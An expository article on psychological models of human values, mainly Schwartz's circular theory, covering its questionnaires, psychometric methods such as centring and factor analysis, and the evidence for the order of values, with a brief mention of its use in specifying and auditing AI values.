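# Psychological Models of Human Values and Their Use in AI Ethics: Schwartz's Theory and the Functional Theory

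## What do psychologists mean by values, and how do they measure them?

In psychology, values are the broad goals that people treat as important across different situations, such as security, achievement, or the welfare of others. Psychologists have been trying to list these goals for more than a century. The most widely used list comes from Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who arranges ten values in a circle according to whether their underlying motives are compatible or in conflict. A newer competing model, the functional theory of Valdiney Gouveia and colleagues, derives six values from two functions that values serve. AI researchers have mainly adopted Schwartz's model, using it both to state which priorities an AI system should follow and to check which priorities its answers reflect. Whether either model suits these uses depends first on what a value is and how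 well it can be measured.

A person's values are the things that person considers important. Steinert (2023) notes in *Psychology and Value* that most psychologists now study values in this sense and treat them as abstract motivational goals that hold across situations. The word has a different sense in "the value of a painting", where it means a quality of the painting, or at least one that somebody attributes to it.

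Schwartz similarly defines values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in someone's life. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), he also lists five formal features on which he finds wide agreement. A value is a belief, concerns desirable ends or ways of behaving, applies beyond any specific situation, guides how people choose and judge, and is ranked relative to other values. Security and independence meet these criteria, while thirst and a preference for blue ties do not.

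The last feature, rank, is important because almost any action serves some values and works against others. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), a chapter written for the European Social Survey, gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while requiring a person to give up some pleasure, novelty and independence. We learn little from knowing that someone values tradition unless we also know what they value more. Psychologists therefore need to measure a person's value profile, meaning the relative importance they give to each value in a model.

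Rohan (2000), in *A Rose by Any Name?*, saw less agreement than Schwartz did and called inconsistent definitions "epidemic" in the field. Part of the trouble is that values are easily confused with attitudes, goals and traits. For example, Ruth might turn down a lift home on a friend's motorbike because she values security, which also matters to her when she picks a job or a savings account. She also dislikes motorbikes, which is an attitude. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, explain that an attitude is a judgement of a particular object and can be positive or negative, whereas values are abstract and mostly positive. Ruth's goal that evening is to catch the 9:40 bus, which she achieves once she is on it, but she will never finish being secure in that way. The psychologist Kurt Lewin made this point about fairness, which guides what people do without being something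 they arrive at. Finally, Ruth is cautious by temperament, which is a trait because it describes what she is like. Steinert distinguishes traits from values by noting that people may explain an action by a trait, but they justify it by a value. Ruth could explain her refusal by saying "I'm a nervous person" and justify it by saying "my safety matters to me".

### From six orientations to 36 values

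Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport published the first widely used value questionnaire in 1931. Hugo Münsterberg had published a formal model of values in 1908, but Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, know of no questionnaire based on it. Vernon and Allport took their scheme from the German philosopher Eduard Spranger, who had described six ideal types of person: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. The theoretical person wants truth, the economic person usefulness, and the political person power. Real people mix the six types, and Vernon and Allport thought the mixture was the key to seeing a personality as a whole. Respondents gave their preferences on controversial statements and then ranked further statements tied to the six types.

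Milton Rokeach objected that these statements captured attitudes. He wanted to measure ideals, the standards people think they ought to live by, and in 1973 he published a survey of 36 of them. Eighteen were terminal values, or desirable end states, such as self-respect and pleasure. The other eighteen were instrumental values, or desirable ways of behaving, such as politeness and courage. Respondents ranked each list from most to least important. Rokeach held that everybody has the same 36 values and differs only in how they rank them. He and others later linked these rankings to a wide range of attitudes and behaviour.

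Rokeach had no theory of the kinds of value there are, so he gathered many candidates from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits. He then cut them down to 36 that differed as much as possible in meaning and correlated as little as possible. He concluded that the 36 were unlikely to reduce to a smaller number of factors, which is unsurprising because he had selected them for low correlations. Gibbins and Walker, in *Multiple interpretations of the Rokeach Value Survey*, offer another explanation, that the values look independent because the survey measures each one badly. When they asked 71 people what they had taken the eighteen terminal values to mean, the answers varied widely.

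Rokeach's account doesn't predict how a respondent who ranks "ambitious" first will rank "helpful". Schwartz credits him with the intuition that personal values oppose social ones and that moral values oppose competence values, but Rokeach never developed it into a theory of how values relate. Without one, researchers who found that a value was associated with some behaviour had to invent an explanation each time. Schwartz and Gouveia both set out to provide such a theory.

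Schwartz also dropped the split between terminal and instrumental values. He cites a study in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 89 values, sixteen of them phrased both as adjectives and as nouns (such as "ambitious" and "ambition"). The phrasing barely affected the results.

### Two ways to ask

Rokeach asked respondents to rank values, but Schwartz asks them to rate each one, which allows ties and longer lists and lets people reject a value outright. In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents read a term with a short gloss, such as "social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak)", and score it as a guiding principle in their life. The scale runs from −1 ("opposed to my values") through 0 ("not important") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Before rating a list, respondents pick their most and least important values on it to anchor the scale.

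People with little schooling find it hard to rate abstract values, so the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) never mentions values. Instead, respondents read a short description of a person, such as "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her," followed by a sentence saying that she likes to do things in her own original way. They then choose one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", to show how similar they are to her. A respondent who answers "very much like me" scores high on self-direction, Schwartz's name for independent thought and action. Schwartz and his collaborators simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

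Both formats deliberately avoid topical subjects. Ronald Inglehart's survey of materialist and postmaterialist values asked people to choose among aims for their country, including fighting rising prices. When other researchers replaced that aim with creating more jobs, the number of people classified as materialists changed substantially, because responses to the original item partly reflected the state of the economy.

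### From ratings to a value profile

Researchers have to analyze people's ratings before they can draw conclusions about values from them. In this invented example, five people rate four portraits from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The first two portraits concern security and the last two concern novelty.

| | Safe home | Stable country | Surprises | Adventure | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
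| Ana | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Eva | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Ana gives adventure a 4 and Ben gives a safe home a 4, but these ratings aren't directly comparable, because Ana scores everything high and Ben scores everything low. Centring corrects for this by subtracting each person's average from each of their ratings. Ana, Ben and Eva then all score +1 on both security items and −1 on both novelty items, so they have the same profile and only use different parts of the scale. Chloe and Dev show the opposite pattern, averaging −1.5 for security and +1.5 for novelty.

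Schwartz considers a correction like this critical when comparing people or groups, because trade-offs between values guide behaviour. He mentions centring as an alternative to a more common method, which keeps the raw ratings and enters each person's average as a control variable. But if Ana really does care more than Ben about all four things, centring removes that difference. It also makes values look more opposed than they do in the raw ratings.

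### Do the items belong together?

Correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, is a first check on whether "safe home" and "stable country" measure the same thing. In the raw ratings, the two security items correlate at 0.9, as do the two novelty items. Each security item correlates with each novelty item at −0.5 or −0.6.

Cronbach's alpha turns this kind of agreement into one figure for a whole scale, its internal consistency. For a scale of *k* items,

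alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Alpha is higher when items rise and fall together, because the variance of people's totals is then much larger than the sum of the item variances. Each security item has a variance of 2.5, and the total of the two has a variance of 9.5, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 5/9.5), or about 0.95. A common rule of thumb treats 0.7 as acceptable. Combining all four items gives an alpha of −0.33, a clear sign that they do not belong in one scale.

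Value questionnaires often miss that mark. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, reports average alphas for the ten values of 0.61 on the SVS, 0.57 on the 21-item PVQ and 0.64 on the 40-item version. The revised questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, does better at 0.77. He defends the low figures by pointing out that each value has only a few items, which he chose to cover different sides of it. Power, for instance, includes both wealth and authority. That is a fair point, and answers to the PVQ are fairly stable over time. When students retook it after two weeks in Israel and six weeks in Germany, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. Even so, an alpha near 0.6 leaves a lot of noise in any one person's score. Older instruments can be less reliable still. Hanel and colleagues gave seven value measures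 to 271 students and left both the Allport–Vernon survey and Rokeach's out of their main analysis because reliability was too low.

Alpha concerns one scale at a time. Confirmatory factor analysis tests a claim about all the items at once. The researcher says in advance which items should group together, and a computer works out what correlations would follow. Say that one underlying preference, for security, drives the first two columns of the table, that another, for novelty, drives the last two, and that the two preferences correlate at about −0.6. Then the correlations should be 0.9 within each pair and about −0.55 between the pairs, and none of the real ones is off by more than 0.05. Now try a single preference running from safety to novelty. To reproduce the two 0.9s it has to predict correlations of about −0.9 between the pairs, which misses by 0.3 or 0.4. The version with two preferences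 wins. (Five people are far too few for a real test, which usually takes hundreds.)

Researchers summarise the misses in fit indices, and three come up constantly:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which no items are related at all. The usual minimum is 0.90, or 0.95 for the strict.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity. Most researchers accept values up to 0.08 and prefer 0.06 or less.
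- The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between predicted and actual correlations, and should stay below 0.08.

These cut-offs are conventions, and two rival models can both pass them on the same data.

With multidimensional scaling, researchers don't have to specify in advance which items belong together. The method uses correlations to map each item as a point, placing items close together when people rate them similarly. The invented ratings fit perfectly on a long, thin rectangle. "Safe home" and "stable country" are at the corners of one short side, and "surprises" and "adventure" are at the corners of the other. The most opposed items, such as "safe home" and "surprises", are diagonally opposite. Schwartz made a map of this kind for each sample from the 56 items of the SVS, then looked for regions that matched his ten values. Because a researcher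 draws the borders between regions after the computer places the points, this method leaves more room for judgement than a fit index does.

AI researchers want a list of values because they can't specify or measure a system's values until someone has decided which values to name. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to what people type. Its developers have to decide what should come first when, for example, honesty and kindness conflict. A value specification states the values a system should follow and their priority, and a value audit measures the values it actually expresses in its answers or actions.

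## How does Schwartz's theory arrange values in a circle?

Schwartz argues that every individual and society must cope with three requirements. People have biological needs, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to survive. He derives his list of values from these requirements, arguing that people turn them into values so that they can talk about them. Because the requirements are the same everywhere, he expects people in all cultures to recognise these values.

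Schwartz derives conformity from two of the requirements, smooth cooperation and group survival, because both depend on people holding back impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and from the independence people need when they deal with one another. Schwartz thinks universalism emerges once people meet outsiders, see that their groups depend on each other and notice that natural resources are scarce.

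| Value | Goal | Requirements behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Biological, coordination |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Biological |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Biological |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | Coordination, group survival |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Coordination, group survival |
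| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | All three |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Group survival |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Coordination, group survival |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | All three |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Biological, group survival |

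The derivation is looser than the table makes it look. The three requirements alone don't determine exactly ten values, so the number also depends on data. Tradition and conformity, for instance, both involve putting other people's expectations before one's own wishes. Conformity means deferring to parents, teachers or bosses, whose expectations may change, while tradition means deferring to customs fixed in the past. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that he keeps the two apart because of empirical findings. He also considered an eleventh value, spirituality, whose goal is to find meaning in life. It met his definition of a value, but he left it out because he doubted that it followed from the three requirements and because it formed a distinct group in only 42% of his samples.

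### Why some values are neighbours and others are opposites

Schwartz places two values close together in the circle if people can pursue both through the same action, and far apart if pursuing one tends to interfere with pursuing the other.

Power and achievement are neighbours on the circle because both concern social esteem. Suppose Farida, a trainee lawyer, wins a difficult case. The win shows that she is good at her job and improves her chances of running the department one day, which would bring her better cases. The two values differ in that achievement is about performing well in particular situations, while power is about holding a dominant position in the wider social system.

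Benevolence and conformity are also neighbours, since both lead people to behave in ways that their families and friends approve of. Suppose Farida visits her grandmother every Sunday. The same visits could express benevolence, if she goes because she cares about her grandmother, or conformity, if she goes to avoid annoying her family.

Achievement and benevolence are on opposite sides of the circle. If Farida spends Saturday preparing a case that will impress her bosses, she can't spend it helping her brother move house. Stimulation and tradition are also opposites. Her family has always celebrated the new year at her grandmother's, and she can't keep that custom if she goes trekking in Nepal over the new year.

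These conflicts are practical, so it isn't contradictory for Farida to care about both her career and her brother. Some actions serve opposite values, as when an ambitious surgeon saves more patients. Schwartz claims only that the goals obstruct each other often enough that people who give high priority to one tend to give low priority to the other.

Each value shares a motive with the next one around the circle. Self-direction and stimulation share an interest in novelty, stimulation and hedonism both involve pleasant arousal, and hedonism and achievement both centre on one's own satisfaction. Power follows achievement, and security follows power because controlling people and resources is one way to reduce uncertainty. Security shares with tradition a wish to preserve existing arrangements, and with conformity a wish for orderly relationships. Benevolence comes next because, like tradition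 and conformity, it ties people to a close group. Benevolence and universalism share a concern for others. Universalism leads back to self-direction because both involve relying on one's own judgement and being comfortable with human differences.

Psychologists call this kind of circular arrangement a circumplex, or a quasi-circumplex when the values keep their order but needn't be evenly spaced. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) cautions that the distances may be unequal, so two values drawn exactly opposite each other may not be the pair in sharpest conflict. The position of tradition is also uncertain. Schwartz first drew it in the same direction as conformity but further from the centre. The 2012 version puts it between conformity and security, although Schwartz and his colleagues consider the older position equally plausible.

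### Four groups and two ways to halve the circle

Schwartz summarises the circle with four higher-order values, which form two opposed pairs:

- Openness to change combines self-direction and stimulation. Its opposite is conservation, which combines security, tradition and conformity.
- Self-enhancement combines achievement and power. Its opposite is self-transcendence, which combines benevolence and universalism.

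Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement, although it is closer to openness in about two-thirds of samples.

The circle also divides into a personal half and a social half. Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power mainly concern outcomes for oneself. Universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition mainly concern outcomes for other people or for institutions. Security is on the border, because it covers both a person's own safety and the stability of their society.

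Schwartz later added another division, between growth and self-protection. People pursue power, security, conformity and tradition partly to ward off anxiety or threats. They are more likely to pursue universalism, benevolence, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism when they are not anxious. Achievement could belong to either half, since people may seek success to win admiration or to confirm what they can do. Combining the two divisions roughly reproduces the four higher-order values. For example, self-transcendence is social and oriented towards growth, while self-enhancement is personal and mostly self-protective.

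### From ten values to 19

Schwartz thinks that motives change gradually around the circle, as colours do around a colour wheel, and he calls this a motivational continuum. The ten values are names for parts of the continuum rather than separate things in the mind. The names are useful even though the boundaries between them are inexact, and a researcher can add another without claiming to have discovered a new motive. When Schwartz first presented the circle in 1992, he called his own division of it "arbitrary" and said that a better one might replace it.

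Two decades later, Schwartz and his colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values.

| Original value | Values in the 2012 theory |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thought (developing one's own ideas and abilities); action (deciding what one does) |
| Stimulation | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Achievement |
| Power | Dominance (control over people); resources (control over material and social resources) |
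| Between power and security | Face (protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation) |
| Security | Personal (safety in one's surroundings); societal (stability in the wider society) |
| Tradition | Tradition |
| Conformity | Rules (obeying laws and formal obligations); interpersonal (not upsetting other people) |
| Between conformity and benevolence | Humility (recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things) |
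| Benevolence | Caring (devotion to the people one is close to); dependability (being someone they can trust) |
| Universalism | Concern (equality and justice for all); nature (protecting the environment); tolerance (accepting people who are different) |

To decide where to divide a value, Schwartz and colleagues first asked whether its definition contained more than one idea. They then looked for signs of a split in maps of questionnaire answers from 344 samples in 83 countries, and in four studies that used confirmatory factor analysis. Stimulation wasn't divided, because its three ideas (excitement, novelty and challenge) stayed together in the data. They added humility because the older questionnaires included items about modesty under tradition, although the definition of tradition didn't mention modesty. Dependability was included tentatively, because there was little evidence for it.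 They also saw hints that health might be a separate value, but its meaning seemed to vary considerably between cultures, and they didn't add it.

The finer division can explain differences that the ten values obscure. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security were more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, while valuing personal security made no difference. The concern is about order in society, which a researcher with only a single security score might mistake for fear about personal safety.

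Researchers can still combine the 19 values into the original ten, the four higher-order values or two halves, depending on how much detail they need. Because the values form a continuum, no single division is the correct one. This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute. If respondents don't distinguish tradition from conformity, Schwartz can reply that neighbouring values ought to blend, but he couldn't say this if they confused tradition with a distant value such as stimulation. The theory therefore depends on the order of the values, and the functional theorists dispute how far a continuum can justify results that don't fit.

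### Schwartz's questionnaires

The SVS and the PVQ rest on different assumptions about what people know about themselves. The SVS works only if respondents have already put their values into abstract terms, whereas the PVQ only requires them to recognise themselves in a portrait. Schwartz compares the SVS with three versions of the PVQ:

| | SVS | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | PVQ-RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 57 | 40 | 21 | 57 |
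| What respondents read | Abstract terms with a gloss | Two-sentence portraits | Two-sentence portraits | One-sentence portraits |
| Most detailed set of values | 10 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Usual time in minutes | 10–20 | 4–8 | 2–5 | 4–8 |
| Minimum age | 16 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Language versions | 43 | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Samples in which all ten values were distinct | 30% | 44% | 79% | 80% |

In the SVS, broad values have more items than narrow ones. Eight of the original 56 items concern universalism and two concern hedonism. The PVQ-21 is a short form for the European Social Survey, which regularly interviews large samples across the continent. The PVQ-RR has three portraits for each of the 19 values, such as one of a woman who thinks it important never to annoy anyone. Each portrait is a single sentence because two sentences can describe two different things. Someone might enjoy thinking up new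 ideas, for example, but not want to do things in an original way.

The last row of the table makes the PVQ-21 look better than it is. All the PVQ-21 samples had more than 1,000 respondents and came from relatively developed countries, and values separate more clearly under each of these conditions. Most samples for the other questionnaires had between 150 and 300 people and came from a wider range of countries. The PVQ-RR separated values about as well with these less favorable samples, so it is probably better at telling values apart.

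None of the four questionnaires mentions a setting such as work or family. Researchers can change the instructions to ask what someone values at work, and the answers may differ from that person's general priorities.

The direction of the scale can also cause mistakes. In most PVQ research, a high number means that the respondent resembles the portrait. The European Social Survey version runs the other way, with 1 meaning "very much like me" and 6 meaning "not like me at all", according to documentation from GESIS, a German social science institute. If researchers don't reverse these numbers, a respondent's most important values will appear to be the least important.

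### How the circle leads to a testable prediction

Most earlier researchers had studied one or two values at a time, for instance by testing whether people who value equality support civil rights. The circle lets researchers predict the pattern of correlations for all ten values at once. Suppose that voting for a left-wing party correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security. Schwartz predicts that the other correlations will fall steadily from universalism to security in both directions around the circle. Neighbouring values should therefore have similar correlations with any variable outside the questionnaire, such as an attitude, a behaviour or age.

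If we plot the correlations in the order of the circle, they should rise and fall roughly like a sine wave. To see why, suppose that people's priorities differ along two independent dimensions, one for each pair of opposed higher-order values. Each value has an angle θ on the circle, and its score combines the two dimensions with weights cos θ and sin θ. If an outside variable correlates with the dimensions at *p* and *q*, and all the values vary about equally between people, its correlation with each value is proportional to

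*p* cos θ + *q* sin θ = *b* cos(θ − θ₀), where *b* = √(*p*² + *q*²).

Here θ₀ is the angle at which the correlation is highest. The right-hand side is a wave with one peak and one trough, on opposite sides of the circle. The wave has this exact shape only if the values are evenly spaced, which Schwartz doesn't claim. If they aren't, the wave will look stretched in some places and squeezed in others, but the correlations should keep their order.

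In this invented example, Farida answers 20 portraits, two for each value, on the usual scale from 1 to 6. Her answers average 4, so her centred score for each value is her mean for that value minus 4.

A researcher wants to know how values relate to people's willingness to move abroad for work. She expects the strongest correlation, 0.40, to be with stimulation. With the ten values spaced evenly around the circle, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, and she can predict the other nine correlations by multiplying 0.40 by the cosine of each value's angle from stimulation. For self-direction and hedonism, the two neighbours of stimulation, the prediction is 0.40 × cos 36°, or 0.32.

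| Value | Farida's answers | Mean | Centred score | Predicted correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5, 5 | 5.0 | +1.0 | +0.32 |
| Stimulation | 5, 5 | 5.0 | +1.0 | +0.40 |
| Hedonism | 5, 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +0.32 |
| Achievement | 4, 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | +0.12 |
| Power | 2, 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.12 |
| Security | 3, 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.32 |
| Tradition | 2, 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.40 |
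| Conformity | 3, 3 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −0.32 |
| Benevolence | 5, 5 | 5.0 | +1.0 | −0.12 |
| Universalism | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +1.5 | +0.12 |

Farida's centred scores are her value profile. She gives benevolence a higher priority than achievement, so she will probably help her brother move. Her answers alone can't test the prediction, because a correlation describes differences between people. To test it, the researcher has to calculate centred scores for several hundred respondents, ask them about moving abroad, and correlate their answers with their scores for each value.

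Her prediction can fail even if she is right about the peak, because she chose only the peak and its height, and the order of values around the circle determined the rest. Suppose she finds a correlation of 0.38 for stimulation, her predicted peak, −0.05 for hedonism and 0.30 for achievement. The dip at hedonism would break the predicted order.

Centring makes part of the prediction easier to satisfy. A person's centred scores always add up to zero, so some of the ten correlations will be negative whether or not Schwartz is right. But centring doesn't force the negative correlations to fall opposite the peak. Borg and Bardi found that centring also makes maps of values look more circular, and that a person's average rating can be meaningful. Schwartz and colleagues centred their scores when they correlated values with other variables, but used the original answers for factor analysis and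 for their maps.

Correlations in real data often follow the wave. In the 2002–3 European Social Survey, more than 35,000 people said whether they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with universalism and hedonism, and negatively with tradition and conformity. The openness values lie between universalism and hedonism on the circle, so a wave that peaks there fits all four results.

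Feldman, Chao and colleagues, in *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, tested the prediction on unethical attitudes and behaviour in three studies with 107,087 participants. They expected unethical conduct to have its strongest positive correlation with self-enhancement, because people who care most about their own success may pursue it at others' expense. They found this pattern in attitudes and in behaviour, both in the laboratory and on Facebook. Self-transcendence and conservation correlated negatively with unethical conduct. Openness to change generally correlated positively with it, but the size of the correlation depended on the context.

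Researchers long judged mostly by eye whether a pattern looked like a sine wave. *Detecting Sinusoidal Patterns from Circumplex Models of Psychological Constructs* (Hanel, Zacharopoulos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a numerical index of fit and applied it to the European Social Survey. The fit was adequate or better for two-thirds of the variables. That is a good result for a prediction about ten values at once, but the circle doesn't describe the other third well.

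The prediction can fail. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* reports that a genetic score for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, correlated with values in the predicted wave. People's measured neuroticism did not, because its correlation with benevolence didn't match the pattern. The fit became significant once the researchers removed benevolence. Schwartz regards such exceptions as clues that several motives are at work, or that special circumstances have strengthened or weakened a value's influence. He may be right in a given case, but an explanation offered after a misfit needs its own test before it can count as support for the theory.

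## How strong is the evidence for the circle?

The evidence is strong for the broad order of values around Schwartz's circle but much weaker for any exact number of values. Most of this evidence comes from people rating how important values are to them. Researchers then check whether values predicted to be neighbours on the circle correlate more highly than those predicted to be opposites.

### Maps of 97 samples

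Schwartz published his first large test in 1992, using the SVS in 20 countries. He averaged the results of the first 36 samples into a single map, on which each of the ten values had its own region, in the predicted order. The test wasn't fully independent, because an earlier version of the theory put tradition in a different place and Schwartz moved it to match these data. Averaging also hides patterns specific to one culture.

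By 1994, Schwartz had a separate map for each of 97 samples, covering 25,863 people in 44 countries. Teachers and university students made up 83 of the samples, so the results are weak evidence about people with no schooling. He counted a region as one of the ten values if at least 70% of its items were ones he had judged in advance to fit that value. At least two judges also searched each map for meaningful regions that the theory hadn't predicted.

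All ten values had their own regions in only 29% of the samples. The most common result, in 39%, was eight separate values and two that mixed together. Achievement had its own region in 94% of samples, but benevolence did in only 63% and conformity in 60%. Under a looser standard that lets neighbouring values share a region, all ten values were in their predicted positions in 84% of samples.

Schwartz measured the order separately, by counting the moves needed to turn each sample's order into the predicted one. For instance, if hedonism fell between self-direction and stimulation, swapping it with stimulation would take one move. Ten samples needed no moves, and the median was 1.7. All but one needed fewer than seven, and under 5% of random orders would come that close. Beating a random order is a weak test, but most samples passed it easily. The two broad oppositions were even more reliable,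 with openness to change opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence in 94.

Spirituality, the possible eleventh value, failed the test, which matters because a method that confirmed whatever the researcher expected would be worthless. Schwartz made the test easier for spirituality by requiring only three of its five items to appear together, but it still had its own region in fewer than half of the samples. The contrast with conformity is less clear, however. Conformity often had no region of its own either, and Schwartz reports how often it shared one with a neighbour but gives no such figure for spirituality, although spirituality was almost always next to tradition or benevolence when it did appear.

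Local researchers could also add values they thought were missing, and in 19 samples they did. Nearly all the added values fell into an existing region that suited them. Chastity, for example, fell in the tradition region. The only new region appeared among Polish teachers and consisted of four values about good citizenship, but among Polish students the same four values fell in the security region.

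### Formal tests

Deciding where one region on a map ends and another begins takes judgement. In *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, Schwartz and Boehnke (2004) ran what they call the first statistical test of the structure, using new data from 10,857 people in 27 countries. They divided the data into two sets of 23 samples. In both sets, the analysis supported ten distinct values, and a modified quasi-circumplex fit the data better than a simple circle with even spacing.

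In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues tested the division into 19 values by giving a new questionnaire to 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. Factor analysis and maps both separated the 19 values, and the maps "largely" supported their order. But the researchers dropped nine of the 57 items for performing badly. Removing items after seeing the answers makes a theory fit those answers better, so the result needed checking on new people.

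Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values*, used data from 3,261 of the same respondents, in nine countries, to test whether the 19 values combine into the original ten and then into the four higher-order values. The RMSEA of 0.055 indicated a good fit, but the CFI of 0.884 was slightly below the usual minimum of 0.90, which they attributed to the model's complexity. They also had to add two links to the model, one between achievement and openness to change and one between conformity and self-transcendence. Both links are between neighbours on the circle, so they do little to weaken the theory.

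*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) reports a test on new people. The researchers gave the PVQ-RR questionnaire to 53,472 people in 32 language versions. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most. Across the groups, the 19 values fell in exactly the predicted order. This is the best single result for the circle, because the sample is very large and the researchers had fixed the order nine years earlier. However, an order that holds across 49 groups taken together may not hold in every one of them. The averaged map of 1992 also looked tidier than most of the samples behind it.

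More recently, *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* mapped the ten values for 1,523 people in Switzerland and 1,149 in the UK who had answered the European Social Survey, and found the circle again in both countries. The maps had a stress of 0.056, where stress measures how far a map distorts the original relationships and 0 means no distortion. Low stress alone would be weak evidence for the circle, because the values could fit well onto a flat map in an entirely different order.

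### What centring does to opposite values

The claim that opposite values conflict is harder to test than it seems, because the usual way of preparing the data creates some opposition by itself. Suppose there is no circle, and the scores for *k* values all have the same variance across people and the same correlation with each other, at any level below 1. We then centre the scores.

Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so the total is the same for everyone and has no variance. The variance of a total equals the sum of the variances of its parts plus the covariances between them (a covariance is a correlation before we adjust it for how much the scores vary). Because we have treated all the values alike, every centred score has the same variance, *v*, and every pair has the same covariance, *c*. There are *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both directions,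 so

*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c* = 0.

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

*c* / *v* = −1 / (*k* − 1).

For ten values, that is −1/9, or −0.11. The result is the same whether the values correlated at 0 or at 0.8 before centring, because the original correlation drops out of the formula. The effect is larger with fewer scores. Four centred scores would correlate at −0.33, and 19 at −0.06.

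A negative correlation between centred scores is therefore weak evidence that two values conflict. A positive correlation between raw scores is also weak evidence that they don't, because some people, like Ana and Ben in the earlier example, tend to rate everything high or everything low. This pushes all the raw correlations upwards, including those between values that conflict.

We can test the order of the values around the circle. In this invented example, ten values are evenly spaced around it, and their raw correlations are all positive.

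| Steps apart on the circle | Raw correlation | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.34 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| 5 (opposites) | 0.20 | −0.43 |

Both columns come from the same data, and in both the correlation falls with every step around the circle. The levels differ, so a reader might conclude from the first column alone that opposite values go together, or from the second alone that they clash badly. Without a circle, the first column would be flat and the second would be −0.11 throughout. Centring can't turn equal correlations into a steady fall, so the fall is evidence that some values are harder to combine than others.

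In real data, unlike in this example, centring can change the order of the correlations as well as their signs. This can happen if some values vary more than others or track people's average ratings more closely. Researchers should therefore look for the fall in the raw correlations too.

The order also leaves open the milder possibility that opposite values are merely unrelated. Cieciuch and colleagues report a small negative correlation between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, the strongest opposition they found on the circle, and they mention no centring. So there is probably some real conflict, but most people seem to manage it without giving up either set of values.

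### Asking what values mean

All these results depend on importance ratings. In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) instead asked people how similar the values are in meaning. In the first of seven studies, 109 psychology students rated all 120 pairs of 16 specific values, such as wealth and social justice, on a slider from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("extremely similar"). The researchers then turned the average ratings into a map.

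To compare this map with Schwartz's, the researchers rotated, resized and, if necessary, flipped it until the two overlapped as closely as possible. They then measured the fit with a score that works like a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. The later studies used other tasks, and two of them also used a second sample from Brazil.

| Task | Participants | Fit with Schwartz's circle |
|---|---|---|
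| Compare 16 specific values in pairs | 109 | 0.86 |
| Compare the ten values in pairs | 111 in the UK, 69 in Brazil | 0.89 and 0.92 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten values | 156 | 0.80 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the four higher-order values | 107 | 0.68 |
| Place 57 specific values on Schwartz's two dimensions | 167 in the UK, 86 in Brazil | 0.73 and 0.72 |
| Sort 57 specific values into piles | 129 | 0.49 |
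| Arrange 57 specific values on a screen | 152 | 0.71 |

Some of these scores are weaker evidence than others, because participants who had to place values on Schwartz's dimensions, or compare them with his four groups, had to answer in terms of his theory. Pile sorting gave participants the most freedom and produced the worst fit. They separated social values from personal ones, which corresponds to the two halves of the circle, but mixed self-transcendence with conservation and self-enhancement with openness to change. Coelho and colleagues suspect that the task caused the poor fit, because some people make only a few large piles and so lose the finer distinctions. Arranging values on a screen also let people group them freely, and it recovered the four groups fairly well, but participants could not have shown a third dimension on a flat screen.

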